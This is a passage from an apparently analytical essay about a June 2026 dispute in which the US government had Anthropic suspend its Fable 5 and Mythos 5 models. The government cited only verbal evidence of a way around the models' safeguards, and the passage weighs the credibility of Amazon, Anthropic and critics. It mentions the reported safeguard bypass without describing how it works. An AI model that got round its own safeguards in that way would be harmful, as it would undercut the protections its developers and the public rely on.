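In June 2026 Anthropic was the one asking for evidence that others were withholding, in a dispute about hacking rather than biology. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models down for everyone for nearly three weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way around the model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon*, reports that the warning came from Amazon's chief executive, and that Sacks called the source a highly credible partner of both sides. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, so its warning was partly against its own interest, although it also develops competing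 models. The government had just fought Anthropic over military contracts, but Sacks denied any connection. Anthropic now had a strong interest in reassuring people, and it argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, had little sympathy for the company, which he said had described its product "as a munition in every press release". Anthropic was better placed than most outsiders to judge the warning, because it had seen a demonstration and could test its own model. It still asked for a process "grounded in technical facts", and its critics ask for much the same when it warns about biology.
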